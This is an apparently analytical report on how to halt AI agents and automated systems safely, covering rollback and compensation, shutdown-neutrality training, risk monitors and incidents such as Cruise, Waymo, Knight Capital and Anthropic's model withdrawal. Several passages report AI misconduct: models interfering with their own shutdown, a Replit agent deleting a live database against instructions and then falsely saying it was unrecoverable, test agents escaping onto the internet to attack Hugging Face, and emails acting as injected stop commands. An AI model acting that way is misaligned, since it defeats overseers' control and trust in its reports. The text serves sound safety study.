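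An agent's halt can also be easier to misuse than a weapon's. Someone who wants to melt a weapon's capacitor has to get a fire close to it, but an agent that stops whenever it reads an instruction to stop may obey anyone who can get text to it. Mostafavi stresses that agents take in data and instructions in the same form, ordinary language, so an email or a web page can work as a command. A rival could interrupt the sauce company's purchases by sending an email. The company would do better to send the halt directly to the controlling program, through a channel that outsiders cannot write to.

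### Where "off" is nearly harmless

Now suppose the agent's job is to fix errors in software. It works on a copy, inside an isolated workspace with no internet connection, and a programmer reviews the result before adding it to the real product. If someone halts this agent at any point, only an unfinished draft remains.

This agent passes, or nearly passes, all four tests. The draft harms nobody and can stay on the disk unsupervised. The host computer can stop the workspace within moments, whatever the agent is doing and whether or not it cooperates. The company loses some time, which matters only if people were depending on the repair. The main weakness is the isolation, which has to work in practice as designed.

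An operator can save the complete condition of software in a workspace like this, called a checkpoint, and return to it later, which no weapon allows. *AgentRewind* (2026) names two general tools that do this for running programs, DMTCP and CRIU, and a third, DeltaBox, that quickly restores the files and processes in an agent's workspace. AgentRewind itself restores the agent's working context together with its surroundings, and keeps information from the abandoned attempt for the agent to use on the next try.

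An agent's information and its surroundings have to match. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that correcting the information does not repair surroundings the agent has already changed. If the operator restores the surroundings but leaves the agent's notes unchanged, the notes may describe conditions that no longer exist.

Few researchers have built such facilities. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. The share was zero before 2025 and 9.5 per cent in 2026. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored state had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

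### Rollback, staging and compensation

Rollback replaces changed records with an earlier copy. The sauce company can do this with its own stock records, but that doesn't change the grower's order book. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also reports, citing several studies from the same year, that restoring a checkpoint can make an agent repeat actions it has already sent out, unless the system keeps a separate record of them. If the manager restored the agent to its state at Monday breakfast, it would find no tomatoes in its records and order another four tonnes.

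A staged commit holds the actions inside the program until all of them are ready. The agent would choose its suppliers and fill in all five orders, and the program would then release them together. Suppose placing the orders one at a time takes three hours and releasing them together takes ten seconds. If a halt were equally likely at any moment, staging would make it about a thousand times less likely to fall between the first order and the last. Real halts are less random, and five payments within ten seconds may themselves prompt a bank to intervene.

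*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a recent design that checks, at the moment of release, whether a proposed action is still valid, then sends it through an "outbox" built so that repeating a request does not repeat its effect. Some suppliers will not hold a price while the agent arranges everything else, which also limits staging.

In compensation, the system takes a new action to offset one it has already taken, without erasing the original. It might cancel an order or ask for a refund. The idea comes from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed handling a long job as a "saga", a series of steps, each with a compensating step to run if the job fails.

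*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that bring this approach to agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the job and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS divides the work into limited stretches and has a separate "Undo Agent" that reverses what the other agents have done. POLAR's own system works out the recovery sequence before the action takes place, so a person can inspect it before approving the action. It rejects actions that fall below a set threshold of reversibility.

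For the sauce company, compensation would mean dismissing the crew, then cancelling the labels, then the tomatoes. Each step depends on somebody else. The staffing agency may charge a fee, the printer may have started the job, and the grower will accept a cancellation only until noon on Tuesday. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* identifies this dependence as the remaining weakness of Planarian, a system that restores local data and replays compensating actions for everything else. Planarian works only if those compensating actions exist and succeed.

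Compensation also has to happen after the halt, so a program with valid credentials must still be running. If the manager stopped the agent by revoking every key, the undo program cannot cancel anything either. The company would need a separate undo program with its own credentials, which let it cancel orders but not place them. In the IAEA's terms, this is an active safety device, and someone has to maintain and test it.

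### Actions that stay done

For some actions, none of these methods work. Once a payment has settled, the money belongs to the supplier, and the company can only ask for it back. If the agent told one jar maker what another had offered, no later email can make the jar maker forget it or restore the company's bargaining position. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by how reversible they are, and it treats disclosure explicitly for this kind of reason. Physical changes are just as hard to reverse. The printer can stop the press, but the finished labels can be used for only one brand of sauce.

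An action's reversibility can also change with time. The tomato order is easy to cancel on Monday afternoon and impossible to cancel on Wednesday, though nothing in the agent's log has changed. A fixed label on the "place order" tool would miss this. Labels may also be untrustworthy. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's supplier mark it as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* notes that, under the standard, users should not trust these marks unless they trust the supplier.

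### Interrupting an action partway

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents recover from faults in the middle of a task. The researchers wrote 36 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database, and kept 12 for the main tests. Each agent did each task twice under matching conditions, once normally and once with a fault, so the researchers could count recoveries only where the agent could do the task without the fault.

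In the main experiment, the fault was a lost acknowledgment. The supplier's server carried out the order, but its confirmation never arrived, so the agent could not determine whether it had bought anything. Similarly, if the sauce company's manager had stopped the agent one second after it sent the order for jars, whoever took over would not have known whether 10,000 jars were coming.

Two small open models completed the task in 83.5 per cent of the fault-free runs. In cases where they had shown they could do the task, they recovered from the fault only 46.7 per cent of the time. Agents that simply retried duplicated an action in 53.3 per cent of trials. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. With simple retries, they recovered 21.5 per cent of the time and duplicated an action in 58.4 per cent of trials.

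The most effective remedy was to change the services that receive an agent's requests. An idempotency key is a label attached to a request that lets the receiving server recognize a repeat and ignore it. When the commercial models attached such keys, recovery rose only to 33.2 per cent, because just three of the 12 services recognized them. Sah and colleagues then added support to all 12, and recovery with the same models reached 97.2 per cent, with no duplicates. How safely someone can interrupt an agent therefore depends heavily on the companies that run these services, which may not know the agent exists.

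The timing of the fault mattered too. On four multi-step tasks, the commercial models recovered at these rates:

| What the agent does after the fault | Fault before any change | Fault partway through the change | Change complete, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Tries again with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Consults its own journal, then tries again | 77% | 0% | 46% |
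| Checks the outcome first, then tries again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The middle column shows the same problem as the earlier hospital example, where patients were in neither booking system. Even the 26 per cent comes from a single task, in which the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. The agent failed the other three tasks every time. In one, a leftover lock file blocked all further changes. In another, the half-finished upload did not show up when the agent checked. In the third, a partly created database table did not match the database's own catalogue. An agent, or a person who takes over from one, needs a way to repair a half-made change as well as see it.

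These experiments also show that software is much easier to test than weapons. When the fault occurred before any change, Sah and colleagues saw no duplicated action in 3,028 trials by agents that could do the task. By the arithmetic Brewer used for weapon parts, this gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate of duplication is below about one in a thousand.

Those trials repeat the same dozen tasks, and Sah and colleagues warn that repetition does not add independent tasks. The trials therefore provide strong evidence about those tasks but weak evidence about others. Weapon designers had few tests, but they could rely on a material's melting point.

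Sah and colleagues tested faults rather than deliberate halts, and their agents were still running and able to respond. Two situations on their list are closer to a halt. In one, the agent's program crashes after receiving the confirmation but before saving a record of it. In the other, a fault occurs while the system is undoing earlier work. They tested neither, and report that their set-up could not faithfully reproduce the crash. They point out that a test that checks only the final answer may count a safe stop as a failure. Developers who train or choose agents by such scores would reward agents that continue instead of stopping safely.

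### Training an agent to be neutral about stopping

Other experimenters have studied whether agents accept being halted. In tests, some leading models have interfered with their own shutdown, although clearer instructions greatly reduced or ended this in the cases Thorstad reviews. The most developed attempt to train away this tendency follows the proposal for an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of designs they had not seen.

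Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose a short run or a long one. It plays the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier choices. In the *i*th run, a coin of value *c* earns the reward

*r* = λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *a* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length. λ is a constant below 1, here 0.9.

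Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one first. If it chooses long again, the multiplier is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95. If it switches to short, the multiplier is 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05. If it always chose long, the multiplier would fall to about 0.2 by the last run. The agent cannot deliberately alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as that length allows.

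On the unseen grids, the trained agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between the two run lengths. Agents with an ordinary reward scored zero. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the available coins, 74 per cent against 64 to 67 per cent. That measure counts only the coins available in the run length the agent chose, so it leaves out what the agent gave up by choosing a short run. Thorstad objects to that loss.

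The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training on 2,048 written scenarios, both models split their choices almost exactly evenly between short and long runs. The harder test used 500 scenarios of a different kind, in which the model could give something up to make a longer run more likely. A neutral model should decline to make that trade.

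| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Scenarios in which influencing it is the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

The two rows give very different impressions. If a model always takes its most likely option, training has almost removed the behaviour. But language models often choose at random according to the probabilities they assign to each option. A model with a 30 per cent chance of influencing its shutdown at each of ten independent opportunities has about a 97 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when it would have given up nothing by doing so, so it may have learned a cruder rule than the one its trainers intended.

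Halting an agent can still leave copies of it running. A reply in the discussion of the June version accepts that neutrality alone does not stop an agent from starting helper agents, but argues that exact copies would also be neutral and that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to keep them secret. That may make the copies easier to find, but the operator still has to halt them.

Neither these experiments nor the theory behind them scores the state in which a run ends. A purchasing agent trained this way might stop without objection when the manager halts it and still leave the company with tomatoes but no jars.

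### Warning before the irreversible step

Halting the agent before it does something that can't be undone would help. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor for this purpose. It tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It uses these to assign one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. An agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider has leaked data, even though each step might look acceptable alone.

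They collected 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, and used 285 of them to estimate how likely an agent is to move between levels. In research and communication tasks, even an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5 per cent from every level.

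On the remaining 72 runs, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught about half the violations. The monitor takes less than a microsecond per step because it only looks up a number in a table.

The type of task may explain most of this accuracy. Across all 357 runs, every research and communication run ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 runs that involved handling data. A rule that flagged every run of both types, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97 per cent) and raised false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 per cent), close to the monitor's own rates. The count of violations is also uncertain, because the labels were based on which tools an agent used and could not reflect whether, for example, it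 had removed the private details from an email.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from how they built the model. An agent's record of exposure can only grow, a violation is permanent, and every other level has some chance of leading to a violation, so the probability of one must reach 1 given endless time. This result is little help in predicting whether a debugging agent that finishes in 20 steps will violate safety.

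Even so, a few steps of warning could help a great deal if they come before the first irreversible action. The monitor can block an action, warn the agent, suggest a safer alternative or pause for a person's approval. The sauce company could get much of the benefit without predicting anything, by having the program pause for approval before the first of any set of linked orders. A halt during that pause would only delay the company, provided someone was there to answer.

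## What happened when deployed automated systems were stopped

People seldom stop a deployed automated system while it is doing harm. Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out what had stopped each system. In about 80 per cent of the incidents, nothing had stopped the system, which either kept running or finished doing the harm before anyone intervened.

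### Who stops a harmful system

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, coded the other 1,400, and excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. That left 1,213, of which 972 had no stop. Perez defines a stop strictly. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez records no stop because the harm was already complete.

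In the other 241 incidents, an organisation usually stopped the system. Companies and other private bodies halted systems in 76 cases, government agencies in 58 and courts in 41, while platforms or cloud providers cut off service in 34. A mechanism built into the system stopped it in only 32 cases. Some systems' effects remained after they were stopped. The Australian government abandoned its automated method of raising debts, known as "robodebt", but a debt it had already raised that way stood until a court set it aside in 2019.

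Perez also judged whether each system could have been stopped, and found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. But Perez counts a stop as possible even if someone would first have had to develop the technology. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. Perez counts this as an incident where a stop was possible, although no system that could have detected the lorry in time existed yet.

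In 632 incidents, a way to stop the system was possible but missing. Usually the missing element was the legal authority to order or carry out a stop, but for agents it was the technology in 30 of 35 cases. The table compares these cases with all the others. Perez gives the share of systems that someone stopped as a percentage. The counts in the second row are calculated from that percentage, and the third row gives the remainder.

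| | Not agents | Systems that assist a human decision | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Stopped | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| Stop available but not used | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Stop missing for lack of legal authority | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Stop missing for lack of technology | 71 | 25 | 30 |

The 30 cases out of 35 exclude 47 incidents in which someone could have stopped the agent but nobody did. Those 47 make up 57 per cent of the incidents in which an agent was not stopped, compared with 26 per cent for systems that are not agents. Better stopping technology would therefore address less than half of the failures to stop agents. Of the 30 technical gaps, 23 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents, too few to support conclusions about an agent that books appointments or buys groceries.

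All these counts depend on judgements made by two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which coded every incident separately under the same written rules. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60 per cent. Some of that agreement is luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

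Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. These values imply that the two models would have agreed by chance about 63 per cent of the time on what had stopped the system, largely because "no stop" is a common answer, and about 41 per cent of the time on feasibility. Perez resolved the disagreements by a set procedure and personally decided the disputed cases about agents or physical harm. Perez also chose 24 hard incidents on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed the coding of five.

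The main pattern holds when Perez keeps only the incidents on which both models agreed. The finer divisions are less certain. The models were less consistent about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it, so the table's columns are less reliable than they look.

The sample also can't show how often people stop AI systems in general. The database records things that went wrong, so it is unlikely to include a stop that prevented harm without attracting attention. At least half of the incidents date from 2024 or later, and visible harms such as deepfakes are easier to report than less visible failures.

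Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved resistance to being stopped, the main concern in the theory. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. However, the data end in May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face described below.

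Perez mainly asks what stopped a system, or what could have stopped it. Individual cases are more informative about the condition people were in afterwards, and the best-documented ones involve robotaxis.

### A safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

Robotaxis are agents designed to stop safely. When one can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it is supposed to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", which often means pulling over and parking. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) warns that the name overstates how safe this condition is. The industry's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal, and the document that defines the term is not presented as a safety standard.

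On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The Cruise car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it did not brake in time. Koopman reconstructs the next nine seconds from reports that Cruise commissioned:

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
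|---|---|
| 0 | The car is travelling at 18.6 mph. Its software records a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins, because her body is resisting the car's movement. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving. |
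| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it slows down. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, to reach its minimal risk condition. Moving out of the traffic lane might have been sensible after the side impact the software had recorded, but not with a person under the car.

This manoeuvre fails the fourth test of a safe state, that the system reaches it without relying on the part that failed. The software had lost track of the pedestrian and misread the collision, and the pullover relied on that same reading. The response to wheel slip was closer to a weak link, because the car did not have to identify a pedestrian, only detect that its wheels were not moving it as expected. Without that response, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. But the response depended on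 working software and came about four seconds too late.

Even the car's final stop was not harmless, because a tyre was resting on a woman's leg. Rescuers had to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her.

Koopman finds no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. Remote staff saw the collision on video almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team did not work out that the car had dragged the woman until 3:45 the next morning. A law firm's investigation, filed by Cruise (2024) with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. In most of those briefings, Cruise played or tried to play a video but did not mention the dragging aloud.

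Cruise kept the rest of its fleet on the road after the crash. Three weeks later, on 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles.

Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking the streets may have encouraged a design that moved out of the way so quickly. He recommends that the cars wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision, even if this holds up traffic. That seems right for a crash, but two years later another company's cars caused problems by waiting for remote staff.

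### Waiting for permission in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and stays where it is until the worker answers.

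This worked well enough for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to come in faster than the staff could handle them, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. It let passengers finish their trips, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, so the total overstates how many stops dark signals caused.

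The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it apparently counted stops as cars. Its count of at least 63 vehicles retrieved by hand fits Waymo's figures, since 63 is just under 4 per cent of 1,593 stops.

A few of those stops did serious harm. According to the SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Emergency crews moved at least two of the cars themselves, which in practice made them part of the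 fallback.

Other drivers can go round one robotaxi waiting at an intersection, but hundreds waiting in a city without traffic lights are a much bigger problem. The remote staff could not treat the cars' requests as separate problems because they all had the same cause. Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all 70 had been on duty and free, each would have had about a dozen cars in the blackout area to look after. A team of that size can handle scattered requests from a large fleet, but not a surge from across a blacked-out district. Weapon designers worry about the same kind of shared cause, where a single event defeats two safeguards that seemed independent.

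The stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the operator's system treats each car as independent. The fleet needed to stop in a set order, much as a chemical plant shuts down, but each car stopped independently.

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars stop less often. It now marks regions that have lost power, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark intersections with fewer requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert so that staff can intervene sooner. Waymo has moved from fail-safe towards fail-operational behaviour because stopping, the supposedly safe state, proved unsafe when many cars did it at once.

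### What it costs to halt a fleet

The next restriction came on 11 November 2026, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The company says there were no injuries or collisions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports these events and adds that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

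This would be graceful degradation of a whole service. Passengers would lose some faster routes but could still travel, and cars already on a freeway could finish their trips before the ban began. This approach suits a fault limited to one kind of road. It would have helped little in the blackout, when the trouble was on city streets.

Halting every car is a less targeted measure, and it also removes any safety advantage the cars have over human drivers. Waymo claimed at the March 2026 hearing that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the city, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

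If that figure is right, human drivers covering the same miles would have had about 8.3 times as many of these crashes (1 ÷ 0.12). When passengers would switch to ordinary cars instead, a regulator who halts every robotaxi because of one fault may therefore cause more injuries than the fault would have. But crash rates don't count the harm a parked car can do, such as the 40 minutes the ambulance lost, so a fleet can have an excellent crash record per mile and still lack a safe way to stop all at once.

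### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A parked car stays where it is, but when a trading program halts, its owner still holds whatever the program has bought, and prices keep moving. The most useful example involves no AI. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a large American broker, malfunctioned. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure in detail.

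The program took large orders, called parent orders, from other parts of Knight's system and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code for it on seven of eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, so an order carrying that flag would run the new code on seven servers and the old function on the eighth.

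Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg. When Power Peg ran again seven years later, it could not detect that a parent order had been filled, so it kept sending orders.

Knight had a chance to catch the error before trading began. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and no one acted on them. In about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders turned into millions of child orders and 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

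Senior staff soon saw a large position building up. Their monitoring tool could not block orders, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the cause while the system was still connected to the market, and in doing so removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

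Knight tried to fix the fault by restoring the earlier software, but that made the problem worse. The rollback would have been safe only if the incoming orders had also returned to their earlier form. Disconnecting the program from the market would have worked even without a diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

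### Why the positions were not inert

By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and would lose money if their prices fell. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own in 74 other stocks. It would have to buy those shares back, at a loss if their prices rose.

Because Knight had bought some shares and sold others, it had some protection against a movement of the whole market. If every share had fallen by 1 per cent, Knight would have lost $35 million on the shares it had bought and gained $31.5 million on those it had sold, for a net loss of $3.5 million. But if the shares it had bought had fallen by 1 per cent while those it had sold had risen by 1 per cent, it would have lost $66.5 million.

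Knight had reason to fear the second pattern because its own trading had distorted prices. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 per cent. Those prices were likely to move back once Knight stopped trading. It eventually lost more than $460 million, about 7 per cent of the combined value of its positions.

Cancelling orders could not have prevented the losses that came after the halt, because an order can be cancelled only while it is waiting at an exchange. Once someone had accepted an order, the trade was complete and Knight owned or owed the shares. To close these positions, Knight had to sell 80 stocks and buy 74, in quantities large enough to move prices against it. This is compensation, like cancelling the sauce company's tomatoes, and it requires staff, a working connection to the market and somebody willing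 to take the other side of the trade.

Current rules deal better with unexecuted orders than with the positions left by completed trades. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues they use. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. The kill functionality does not extend to trades that have already gone through.

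The American market access rule, adopted in 2010, focuses on checking orders before they leave the firm. Brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that would exceed the firm's preset capital limits. They must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight was already subject to the rule when its program failed. It paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

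Capital limits are probably the more valuable protection. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked it to anything that could block an order. Its positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average. If all of them had passed through that account at that rate, a working limit would have stopped the program in about a second. Knight would still have been exposed to price changes, but a 1 per cent move against a $2 million position would have cost it $20,000. Such a limit keeps the harm small whenever the halt comes, though it does not make the state after a halt harmless. The hospital's agent limits harm in the same way by moving one appointment at a time.

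### When a software agent acts first

Software agents can also do damage faster than a person can react. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and had told it to make no further changes without permission. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and he found out too late to stop it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

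The agent then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked. The harm was therefore much less than the agent's report suggested, but only because backups existed outside the agent's control and a person thought to check. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistakes would affect a copy.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion with the help of its own agents. Unlike Lemkin, who knew whose agent had done the damage, the team did not know where the intrusion came from. Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

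Hugging Face could therefore protect its own systems, but it could not ask the operator to halt the agents, because it did not know who the operator was. A victim controls none of the six places where Perez says someone can halt an agent. For those four days, nobody could be sure that blocking the intrusion had also ended the activity behind it.

People were still mistaken afterwards about what had happened. The first public account described a single system that had strayed from its task. Two reports published on 26 August, more than a month after the break-in, instead described a group of about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Anyone who had relied on the first account to decide what to shut down would have been looking for only one agent.

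## What happens when AI that others depend on is withdrawn

Hugging Face wanted the agents in its systems stopped, but most people who use an AI service want it to keep running. Stopping it can harm them even when the AI is working properly. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's newest models, and within hours the company withdrew both from every customer.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

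Claude Fable 5 was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

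| When (US Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. |
| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take them down. |
| 5:21 p.m. | The written order arrives. |
| 8:50 p.m. | A public notice says that Anthropic has suspended both models. |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5. |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
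| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

The 90-minute deadline comes from an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to act. Customers had no such warning, since the 8:50 p.m. notice logged by the outage tracker IsDown (2026) announced a suspension that had already happened.

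Anthropic disputed the reason for the order, and it later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. But it complied, and the halt depended both on its compliance and on the companies that resold the models. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Amazon's cloud business told customers Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". GitHub removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot.

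Even then, banks and technology firms among the roughly 200 organisations in Anthropic's cyber-defence programme could still use Mythos Preview, an older version closely related to the withdrawn models, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed this publicly.

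The halt was too broad in one way and too narrow in another. It was too broad because Anthropic could not halt the service for only some people, so it also cut off American users whom the order did not cover. A system can degrade gracefully only if its operator has already built in a way to shut off part of it and keep the rest running.

### Going back to last week's model

Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers had an obvious fallback. GitHub (2026) told Copilot users that Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were unaffected. These models were less capable than Fable 5, but everyone had relied on them until Tuesday of that week.

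Switching was less smooth for work already under way. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated jobs frozen mid-task and that companies hurried to substitute rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Software set to call Fable 5 by name failed. The web-hosting company Netlify warned on 13 June that requests to the model through its gateway were failing. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident "resolved" two days later, although the model did not return until July.

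A fallback can also be too slow to finish what the faster system began. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. If Stripe had lost access to the model halfway through, its engineers would have needed over a month to finish by hand. They could have gone back to the old code instead if they had kept it and nobody had built anything on the new version.

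Foreign customers also learned that their supply depended on a government that had no obligation to them. Fortune (2026) describes many of Europe's largest companies as collateral damage in a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. Access to Mythos 5 returned first to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (GovCon Wire, *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*), while a European electricity company with the same need had to wait.

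### Why three days is a weak test

Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn. That is hardly enough time for a company to dismiss the staff who used to do the work, retire the old software or forget how it managed before. According to CXM (2026), the British MP Alistair Carns wrote on the evening of the withdrawal that British companies had been testing the model and British hospitals had been piloting it. Even if so, a pilot that began when the model was released would not have replaced any staff by then.

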